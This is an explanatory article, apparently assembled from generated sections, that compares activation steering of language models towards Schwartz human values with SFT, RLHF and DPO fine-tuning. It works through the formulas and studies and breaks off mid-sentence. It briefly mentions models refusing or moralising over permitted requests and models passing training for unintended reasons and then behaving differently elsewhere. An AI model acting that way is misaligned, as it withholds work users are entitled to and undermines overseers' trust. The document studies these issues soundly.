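# Value steering of language models compared with fine-tuning on human preferences

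## What value steering changes, and what fine-tuning changes

Value steering changes which human values a language model's answers express while the model is running, without changing its parameters. Developers do it by putting an instruction in the prompt, editing the numbers the model computes as it processes text, or adjusting the probabilities of its next words. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further to build values into its parameters, most often using human judgements about which of two answers is better. The choice between the two methods matters most for questions with no single correct answer.

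Someone might ask whether to leave a secure job for a risky one. If the answer prioritizes security, it will start with the rent and the people who depend on the salary, and the advice will probably be to stay until the new venture has some money behind it. If the answer prioritizes self-direction, the value of choosing one's own course, it will start with how rarely such a chance comes up, and the advice will be to go. Neither answer has to be wrong, since both can rest on the same facts.

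Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, put a dilemma of this kind to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The person asking had been offered a six-month funded residency to make a series about street vendors, but also coordinated medicine deliveries for three older neighbours and took the late bottle shift for a sister's newborn twins. When the prompt supplied only age, gender, politics and ethnicity, the model advised giving up the residency for now. But this person's survey answers ranked achievement and self-direction high, and when the researchers directed the model towards those two values by prompting, steering or training, it reversed its advice. This is a single example, chosen as an illustration, but it shows that the recommendation itself can change, not only the tone.

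### Values, the circle and the profile

Most of this research borrows its idea of a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. This breadth distinguishes a value such as obedience, which can matter at work, at school or in sport, from an attitude towards a particular thing. A value's importance is always relative to that of other values. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and security at the expense of hedonism and self-direction, and Schwartz argues that this trade-off guides what people do. In research on language models, the term describes text. Researchers rate how strongly an answer's recommendation and reasoning reflect a value such as security, without having to decide whether the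 model cares about anything.

Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. The table lists them in that order, so the values in its first and last rows are next to each other on the circle.

| Basic value | Central goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
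| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change, bordering on self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
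| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Values next to each other on the circle share a motivation, and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, pursuing personal success fits well with pursuing power but tends to get in the way of helping others. The four groups therefore form two opposing pairs: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Schwartz reports this structure in samples from 67 nations.

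A 2012 revision of the theory divided the circle into 19 narrower values. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, list how the old values map onto the new ones. For example, security divides into personal and societal security, and self-direction into autonomy of thought and of action. Some work on language models uses 20 values. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, use a list that adds objectivity as another form of universalism.

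A value profile is a list of numbers that records how much a person or group cares about each value. Researchers usually obtain it from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes imaginary people and asks respondents to rate, on a six-point scale, how much each one resembles them. Sommer and colleagues print the newest wording, in which the item for personal security is "It is important to this person to be personally safe and secure." A longer version has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values.

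To score a value, the researcher averages the items that belong to it, then subtracts the respondent's average over all items, because some people rate nearly everything as important and others hardly anything. Someone who averages 4.2 overall, 5.5 on personal security and 3.0 on autonomy of action would score +1.3 on security and −1.2 on autonomy. Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected such profiles from 959 people in the United States. Since no question involves all 19 values, they had a language model mark which ones a given question raised, multiplied those marks by the person's scores and kept the top two as targets. In the residency case, the targets were achievement and self-direction, although the same person also ranked wealth high.

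Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, analysed answers from 53,472 people and found that the questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. When students in Israel and Germany answered an earlier version twice, some weeks apart, Schwartz found that their two sets of scores correlated at between 0.62 and 0.88 for the ten basic values, which is decent for a short questionnaire. A model that matched a profile to the decimal would therefore be matching some measurement error too.

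### Weights and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so researchers call each token's running vector its residual stream (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). A layer has two main parts, attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

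Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while activation steering changes its activations. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they stay the same for every user and question until someone trains the model again. Activations are the results of that computation, including the residual stream, and the model produces them afresh for each text. The additive design of the residual stream makes steering workable. If a researcher adds something to the stream at layer 15, layer 16 takes the altered sum as its input, and the change carries through to every later layer.

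### What each method does, and when

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, and the stage when people use it is called inference. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) sorts alignment methods by the stage at which they apply and by whether the values end up spread implicitly through the weights or explicit in the activations.

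Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step after pretraining. Developers collect questions with answers they approve of, and training adjusts the weights until the model gives a high probability to answers like those. If the examples consistently favour security, the model learns to favour it too, along with learning the examples' format and tone.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally follows SFT. Annotators compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. The language model then writes new answers, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. The annotators' values influence the language model only through these scores.

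Direct preference optimisation (DPO) belongs to the same stage and uses the same kind of data, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it doesn't need a separate reward model. Training adjusts the weights directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of extra matrices that add to a model's original weights. Training, whether by SFT or DPO, fits only these matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Developers can attach or remove the adapter at inference, which makes the distinction between training-time and inference-time changes less clear. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used DPO to train one adapter for each Schwartz value and attached the ones relevant to each question.

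Activation steering acts only at inference and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the original behaviour returns when steering stops. Researchers write contrast pairs, each made of two texts that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they express the target value. They run the model on both texts, record the activations and take the difference, which gives a direction called the value vector. While the model generates an answer, they add this vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number called the steering strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) demonstrates this with a single pair, "Love" and "Hate". Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful".

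Two other methods also act at inference. A values prompt is an instruction that names the values an answer should follow, and the model processes it along with the question. In reweighting, a program raises or lowers the probabilities of candidate next tokens just before the software picks one.

### The other meaning of "value"

In work on reweighting, "value guidance" often refers to the value function of reinforcement learning, which predicts future reward, rather than to human values. Given a partial answer, a value function estimates how well the finished answer will score. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, trained a network to make this estimate and used it to favour promising tokens. Their reward came from an existing reward model, applied to public collections of prompts and answers chosen for helpfulness, harmlessness and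 honesty. They did not target security or tradition as Schwartz defines them.

The two senses of "value" would coincide if the reward measured how well an answer fits a person's value profile, because a value function would then steer towards human values. With any other reward, a strong result for value guidance is evidence that the method raises reward, but it leaves open whether the method can favour security over self-direction on request.

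### The case for steering, and the reply

Proponents of steering object to how models are trained on preferences. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF and DPO condense many people's preferences into one fixed objective, while the right orientation depends on the person and the conversation. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that annotators hold incompatible values, and that minority values lose out when majority votes or averages settle the disagreements. The resulting reward model then stays frozen until the next round of training.

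Evidence suggests that a single policy serves people unevenly. Liscio and colleagues examined three unsteered instruction-tuned models in staged conversations, and all three leaned towards self-direction over security and towards universalism over power. People can differ widely on such values even within one country. In Schwartz's data, Israeli students with nationalist views averaged 4.63 for security on the six-step scale and those with liberal views averaged 3.72, so a fixed lean cannot suit both groups. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared the values in unpersonalised answers with individual users' profiles and found an average rank correlation of only 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match.

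Another argument for steering is speed. RLHF needs a lot of human annotation, as Abootorabi and colleagues point out, and each new target requires new data and another training run. The "Love" and "Hate" vector required only those two words and no training.

Proponents also say that people's values change, but this is a weaker argument for a method that can switch quickly than the fact that users' values differ. Schwartz's theory treats values as fairly stable, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on that stability when they store a profile and reuse it. Upheaval can unsettle people's values. Sommer and colleagues describe Ukrainian refugees in Germany who asked interviewers whether to answer as their pre-war or present selves. But most people's values stay much the same from day to day, while the questions they ask involve different values.

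Poole and Jahanbakhsh classified 92 of 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, as requests for personal advice. Central values conflicted in 23 of those 92. Twenty-three in 10,000 is a small share of use, though they call the estimate conservative because it leaves out longer conversations and other kinds of task.

The reply to proponents of steering is that fine-tuning makes a model usable in the first place. A base model continues text, and it may well continue a request for advice with three more requests for advice. Abootorabi and colleagues, who work on steering, grant that RLHF is highly effective at matching behaviour to human preferences. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* concedes that fine-tuning is more flexible and doubts that steering could teach a model a new skill. In their experiments, Liscio and colleagues and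 Poole and Jahanbakhsh all started from models that had already gone through post-training, so their results concern adjusting a working assistant.

The best evidence against the reply comes from Hu and colleagues. They took Qwen3 base models, intervened on as few as 20% of the tokens, and in several settings matched or beat the post-trained versions. This shows that a strong base model can behave like an assistant without any change to its own weights. But the network that guided it was just as large and had learned from a reward model's scores, so the method still depended on preference training, which now took place in a second network.

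### Three yardsticks

A comparison of these methods needs agreed measures, and three of them cover most of what the studies test.

Controllability means changing the requested value by the requested amount without changing others. A method can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Any change in a value other than the target is leakage, which some papers call spillover. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 51 people rate how strongly answers expressed various values, again on a six-point scale. A prompt that named two target values raised the ratings for those values by only 0.19 and left the others almost unchanged.

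Whether leakage is a fault depends on whether the target is one value or a person's whole set of priorities. If the circle is right, a person who cares more about security will tend to care less about stimulation, so Abootorabi and colleagues count it in a method's favour when steering one value also raises its neighbours and lowers its opposites. But a user who asked for a little more caution might consider it a fault if the model also told them to obey rules.

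The costs include data, training, serving and each change of target, and lowering one can raise another. A developer who wants one fixed value profile for a million users pays for training once, while one who wants a separate profile for each user pays for every switch. Activation steering also requires access to the model's internal activations, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's API unless the company exposes those activations.

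A method generalises if it works in situations unlike those used to build it. Researchers often construct value vectors and adapters from short, invented dilemmas, while real users bring other topics, continue the conversation and argue back. Liscio and colleagues ran ten-turn conversations in which a simulated user pushed towards one value and the steering sometimes pushed towards its opposite. Effects that looked successful early on often faded or reversed before the end.

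## How fine-tuning puts values into the weights

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers. Suppose the model has only two possible answers to the earlier question about leaving a secure job for a risky one. It gives the security answer with probability 0.8 and the self-direction answer with probability 0.2. To make the model favour self-direction, a developer has to raise the second probability. SFT, RLHF and DPO all do this, using different kinds of data.

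In the usual notation, x is a question, y is an answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model replies to x with y. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The developer can write the example answers from scratch, or take a large collection of existing answers, label each with the values it expresses and keep the ones that favour self-direction. Training then minimises the loss

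$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where E is the average over the examples and log is the natural logarithm. An example answer with probability 0.2 adds 1.61 to the sum, and one with probability 0.65 adds only 0.43. The training program works through the examples in small batches, calculates how the loss would respond to a change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

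The loss reaches its minimum when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If 70% of the examples for questions like this one favour self-direction, a perfectly trained model will favour it 70% of the time. SFT therefore reproduces whatever mix of values the examples contain, even if nobody chose it. The labels help the developer select examples, but they don't appear in the loss.

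### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In the standard procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the SFT model itself writes the pairs of answers that annotators compare. To turn the annotators' choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

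Here r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, annotators should split evenly between them. If the self-direction answer's reward is 2 higher than the security answer's, they should choose it 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward for a question doesn't change it.

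The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training it doesn't require anyone to name a value. If annotators prefer the self-direction answer 88% of the time, its reward will be 2 higher than the other answer's, whether they liked its values, its clarity or its length.

The language model then trains on the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

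The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second penalizes differences from the starting model, π_ref. This penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own answers, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and because the language model may otherwise produce only a few high-scoring answers. Generating text involves picking discrete tokens, so developers can't optimise the objective by ordinary differentiation. They typically use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers, scores each one by its reward minus the penalty, and updates the weights in small steps.

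### What the penalised objective settles on

The objective has an exact solution. For a single question, its two terms combine into one sum:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;=\; -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The quantities π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) in the last denominator don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

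$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective equals β log Z − β·D_KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so the objective is highest there. The best model's probabilities under this objective are therefore the starting probabilities, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1.

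In the job example, suppose the security answer has a reward of 0 and the self-direction answer has a reward of 2. With β = 1, the security answer's weight stays at 0.8, and the self-direction answer's weight becomes 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing by the total of 2.28 gives the self-direction answer a probability of about 0.65. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and the probability rises to about 0.93.

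The penalty is why training at β = 1 stops at 0.65. Before fine-tuning, the model scores 0.40 on the objective, since its average reward is 0.2 × 2 and its penalty is zero. At 0.65 the score is 0.82. A model that always gave the self-direction answer would earn the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a score of 0.39, slightly lower than before fine-tuning.

The result depends as much on the answer's starting probability as on the reward. If the self-direction answer had started at 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same reward gap at β = 1 would have raised it only to 0.13. A value that earlier training has made rare will stay fairly rare unless the reward gap is large or β is small.

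A small β can also turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 in favour of self-direction, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. At β = 1, the trained model reproduces the annotators' split. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it gives the self-direction answer 98% of the time. *The Specification Trap* argues that preference training underrepresents minority values, and a small β is one way this can happen.

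After training with plain RLHF, the weights reflect one β and one reward function. A developer who would have preferred β = 0.5 to β = 1 can't change it in the finished model. A user can't adjust the mix of values either, because the reward model has already combined all considerations into a single number. Some decoding methods approximate the same formula at inference, where β remains adjustable, and some fine-tuning methods build in an adjustable setting.

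### Direct preference optimisation

DPO uses the same solution in reverse. If the best model for a given reward is π*, then the reward must be recoverable from π*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real model. But it is the same for both answers to a question, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore replace the reward model's training loss with one that involves only the language model:

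$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and g(y) is the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The numbers from the job example confirm that the two routes agree. At β = 1 the self-direction answer went from 0.2 to 0.65 and the security answer from 0.8 to 0.35. The logarithms of those two ratios are 1.18 and −0.82, and their difference is 2, the reward gap that the example started with.

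DPO gives a pair more influence on a training step when the model ranks it wrongly. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.12 once the model's implied reward gap reaches 2 in the right direction. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate. With the weighting, DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as simpler and more stable to train.

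The equivalence with RLHF assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that training finds the optimum. But most datasets record only one choice per pair of answers. If the annotator chose the self-direction answer, the loss keeps falling as the model favors that answer over the other more strongly, and it never reaches a minimum. The final strength of a value then depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β.

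### Training towards a stated profile

Preference data record which answer people preferred, but not why. An alternative is to state the desired values and reward the model for matching them. In 2024 Yao and colleagues introduced one such method, BaseAlign, together with FULCRA, a dataset of model answers scored on Schwartz's basic values. A separate model, called an evaluator, can be trained on scored answers like these to estimate how strongly a new answer expresses each value.

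The target is a value profile, which a developer can write by hand or derive from survey data. The reward is the closeness of the answer to the target:

$$r(x,y) = -\sum_i \left| t_i - v_i(x,y) \right|$$

where t_i is the target for value i and v_i is the evaluator's score for the answer. Suppose the target is 0.8 for security and 0.2 for self-direction. An answer that scores 0.9 and 0.1 misses by 0.2 in total, and one that scores 0.1 and 0.9 misses by 1.4, so PPO will push the model towards the first. Unlike a reward for expressing as much security as possible, this one penalises overshooting. An answer that scores 1.0 on security is further from the target than one that scores 0.8.

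Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended BaseAlign to other lists of values in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*. They argued that Schwartz's list describes people and may not suit models well, so they derived a new one from text that models produce. They measured 33 models under 21 value prompts and grouped the results into five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They used preference data to set a target for each value, choosing the number closest to the scores of preferred answers and furthest from those of rejected ones.

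With the same evaluator, training on the five factors produced a harmlessness score of −1.26, against −1.40 for Schwartz's ten values, and a helpfulness score of 2.16 against 2.13. The helpfulness gain is tiny. The experiment shows that a profile can be a workable training target, but neither score measures how closely the model's answers matched the profile. Ye and colleagues also note that the method assumes a single, consistent target. A second population with a different profile would need a second training run.

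### Which stage sets the values

Most deployed models go through SFT and then some form of preference training, so it matters which stage shapes their values more. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of models throughout both stages and tested each copy. They started from four base models: Llama-3 3B and 8B, and Qwen-3 4B and 8B.

The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 contested topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic. In a sample of 100, the classifications agreed with human judgement 92% of the time. "Value" here means a stance on a public issue, which is narrower than Schwartz's sense of the word.

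SFT changed these stances quickly. Bhatia and colleagues trained on two public datasets, the WildChat conversations and Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, a shift that was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts reflected the training data, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

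Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these stances were side effects. WildChat's neutrality came largely from GPT-3.5, an older model whose answers the dataset contains. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals or near-refusals, while only 38% discussed both sides.

Preference training then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model, using two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. On abortion, training on UltraFeedback moved no stance by more than 0.13. They describe the overall effect as minimal, which slightly understates it, because on climate change SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. Both shifts were smaller than the largest one from SFT.

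They trace the weak effect to the data. In most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in length, tone or style. The formula for π* predicts a weak effect from such pairs. If two answers differ in values but receive the same reward, exp(r/β) multiplies both their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays where SFT left it. A target profile distilled from preference data, like the one Ye and colleagues used, has a similar weakness. When preferred and rejected answers score alike on a value, the data give little guidance about where the target for that value should lie.

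To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built preference data with a wide gap between the preferred and rejected answers. For 9,453 prompts, they had a larger model write one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. They labelled the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the dataset and reversed the labels in the other. The table shows the resulting change in the probability of the preferred stance for models that had already undergone SFT on WildChat.

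| Topic and model | DPO towards support | DPO towards opposition | PPO towards support | PPO towards opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, Llama-3-3B | +0.84 | +0.90 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Abortion, Qwen-3-4B | +0.85 | +0.62 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Immigration, Llama-3-3B | +0.53 | +0.46 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Immigration, Qwen-3-4B | +0.56 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Climate change action, Llama-3-3B | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
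| Climate change action, Qwen-3-4B | +0.37 | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

When the gap is wide, DPO can override what SFT established. Llama-3-3B went from almost never opposing abortion to opposing it at least 90% of the time. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO moves a model only part of the way when the data contradict its earlier leaning. That fits Qwen-3-4B's results on immigration and climate change, but Llama's stance on abortion reversed almost completely.

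PPO hardly changed the models even with this data, which the researchers attribute to its penalty for drifting from the starting model. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, and the PPO runs used a weaker penalty (a β of 0.05, against 0.1 for DPO), which should have allowed more drift. The PPO runs also used a learning rate 20 times lower, so the training settings may explain the difference as much as the algorithm does.

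Evidence from another model complicates the claim that SFT dominates. *Where do LLM values come from* follows Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose training data and intermediate stages are public. The researchers asked the model 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values, and ranked the values by how often its answers favoured them. The ranking changed markedly during SFT and again during DPO, but very little during the final reinforcement learning stage. Values related to safety rose during SFT and fell back during DPO.

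The two studies can be reconciled. SFT comes first and sets a starting point, and the effect of DPO then depends on how its preferred and rejected answers differ. For example, pairs that consistently prefer helping over refusing would differ widely on the values that changed in Olmo. Reinforcement learning probably didn't change Olmo's values because the rewards at that stage came only from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and not from preferences.

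*Where do LLM values come from* reports that many models' value rankings correlate strongly with how often expressing each value means refusing the request. Together with the refusals in WildChat, this suggests that part of the apparent change in values in both studies is a change in willingness to answer.

### Written statements of values

The companies behind the most widely used models now write down the behaviour they want and train towards it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's document, the Model Spec, as a target for training and evaluation, usually written to be up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that a revision on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should respond to false premises and to teenagers who seek a relationship with the assistant, and added a section on being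 clear about capabilities and limits. Anthropic calls the equivalent document for its Claude models a constitution.

A document can determine the training data, though it can't enter a loss function directly. Rafailov and colleagues describe an established method in which a language model compares answers against a written rubric and produces preference labels that annotators would otherwise supply. The training objectives stay the same. OpenAI leaves its training methods out of the Model Spec and says that different kinds of behaviour often need different techniques.

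The Model Spec illustrates its principles with pairs of answers. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant answer supplies the plan, and the non-compliant one begins with ethical questions about the business. Both answers are competent and differ mainly in whether they put the user's autonomy or the model's moral concern first. A preference dataset full of such pairs would have the wide value gap that UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF mostly lack.

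The document contains some hard rules, which users and developers can't override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. It doesn't prescribe a value profile in Schwartz's sense. OpenAI wants people to be able to change the tone and even the point of view of an answer within safety limits, and argues that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs between values are right. Training of this kind is meant to make a model give a default answer to a question such as whether to leave a secure job, but depart from that answer when the user asks, which is the behavior a values prompt relies on.

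*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of test scenarios that OpenAI also published to check how closely its models follow the Model Spec. The company acknowledges that they don't yet follow it fully. Training can lag behind revisions or accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

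## How a value vector is built and applied

A value vector captures different things depending on which contrast pairs researchers write and how they reduce the recorded activations to a single direction. Its effect on an answer also depends on where they add it and how strongly.

### From contrast pairs to a direction

The "Love" and "Hate" vector in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* came from one pair, so anything else that happened to distinguish those two words went into the vector too. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), computes

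$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\right]$$

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the two texts of a pair, N is the number of pairs and h_ℓ(x) is the residual stream at layer ℓ when the model reads x. Accidental differences that vary from pair to pair mostly cancel in the average, and the difference that all the pairs share remains.

Each of their pairs used a two-option question, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Both texts contain the same question and end in an answer letter, A in one and B in the other, and the researchers recorded the activations at that letter. Only this token differs, so the texts are matched about as closely as possible. The letter is still an accidental difference, but it cancels out if the answer showing the target behaviour is A as often as B. In the early layers, the activations separated only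 by letter. They began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the model.

The other common method trains a linear classifier to tell the positive texts' activations from the negative ones:

$$P(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here w is a list of weights, one for each coordinate of the activation, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and v is the direction perpendicular to it.

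Taking the mean difference and training a classifier can give quite different vectors. Suppose an activation had only two coordinates. The first is 4 higher on average in the positive texts and fluctuates with a standard deviation of 4. The second is only 1 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean difference is (4, 1), which lies mostly along the first coordinate. If the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, the best classifier divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, giving (0.25, 4), which lies almost entirely along the second. The classifier's direction is therefore better for detecting the value, but it may not be better for changing an answer, because later layers might respond more to the first coordinate.

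A third option is to take the first principal component of the pairs' differences, the axis along which they vary most. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation (2026)* surveys these methods and chooses the mean difference as simpler and well supported. All three methods assume that a value corresponds to a single direction, but some evidence on generalisation casts doubt on this.

### What the pairs must hold constant

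Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the classifier method to Schwartz's ten basic values in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. They call their system ConVA. They first asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote security and 100 that resist it. The positive sentences were full of words such as "online", "digital" and "financial", which hardly appeared in the negative ones. The two sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent context words.

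If most of the example sentences about security mention computers, a classifier can separate them from the other sentences by detecting that topic. The resulting vector would point towards digital security, and a model steered with it might tell someone considering a risky job to back up their files. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, because averaging removes only incidental differences that vary from pair to pair, and the mention of computers recurs in most pairs.

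The solution was to match the contexts of the positive and negative texts. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 100 positive texts in four batches of 25, one for each combination of first or third person with statements or questions. It then wrote a counterpart to each text in which the character does the opposite, while the grammar and setting stay as close as possible. In a positive text, for example, Maria might put her savings in an insured account so that her family can rely on them. In the negative text, she would put the same savings into a friend's new company so that her family can share the adventure. The prompt also required the negative text to justify the character's choice, so that each pair would contrast two values rather than a good decision with a bad one.

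With matched pairs, the two sides shared 17 of their 25 most frequent context words, including "financial" and "family". The words found on only one side now related to the value, such as "safe" and "secure" on one side and "freely" and "unpredictability" on the other. Three people checked 200 of the texts across the ten values and judged 98%, 99% and 95% of them suitable. Vectors from matched pairs also steered better than those from the original sentences.

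The matching may not have completely removed the digital sense of "security". Jin and colleagues identified the tokens that each vector most promotes near the end of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hedonism gave "indulge" and "treats", and benevolence gave several forms of "volunteer". Security gave "diligence" and "awareness", but also "Installing" and "/security", which look more related to software than to safety. Apart from "politician", the list for power was mostly fragments and unrelated words. Power was also among the values on which steering succeeded less often.

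The researchers conclude that 100 pairs per value are enough, though that seems close to the minimum for some values. When they used only 80% of the pairs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, control of hedonism and stimulation didn't get worse, but success on achievement and power fell by about 13% to 40%.

Pairs are also flawed if they change several values at once. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, used workplace scenarios that each involved several of 21 organisational values, such as confidentiality and innovation. They first contrasted answers that followed all of a scenario's values with answers that violated all of them. The resulting vectors for different values had an average cosine similarity between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They were nearly identical because each mostly represented compliance in general.

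They then generated both answers from prompts that were identical except that one left out a single value. They kept a pair only if a judge model found that the answers differed on that value and that both still complied with at least half of the others. The average size of the cosine fell to about 0.1 on two of the three models and to 0.45 on the third. But for Qwen2.5-7B, the filter kept only 384 of roughly 2,965 candidate pairs, about 18 per value.

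The negative texts also determine the vector's starting point. Jin and colleagues used texts that oppose the value, so their vectors run from opposition to support. Abootorabi and colleagues used neutral answers in their collection of about 26,000 samples, so their vectors start from indifference instead. Subtracting a security vector of the first kind should make a model argue against security, while subtracting one of the second kind may only make security less prominent.

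### Where to add the vector

As a formula, the steering step is

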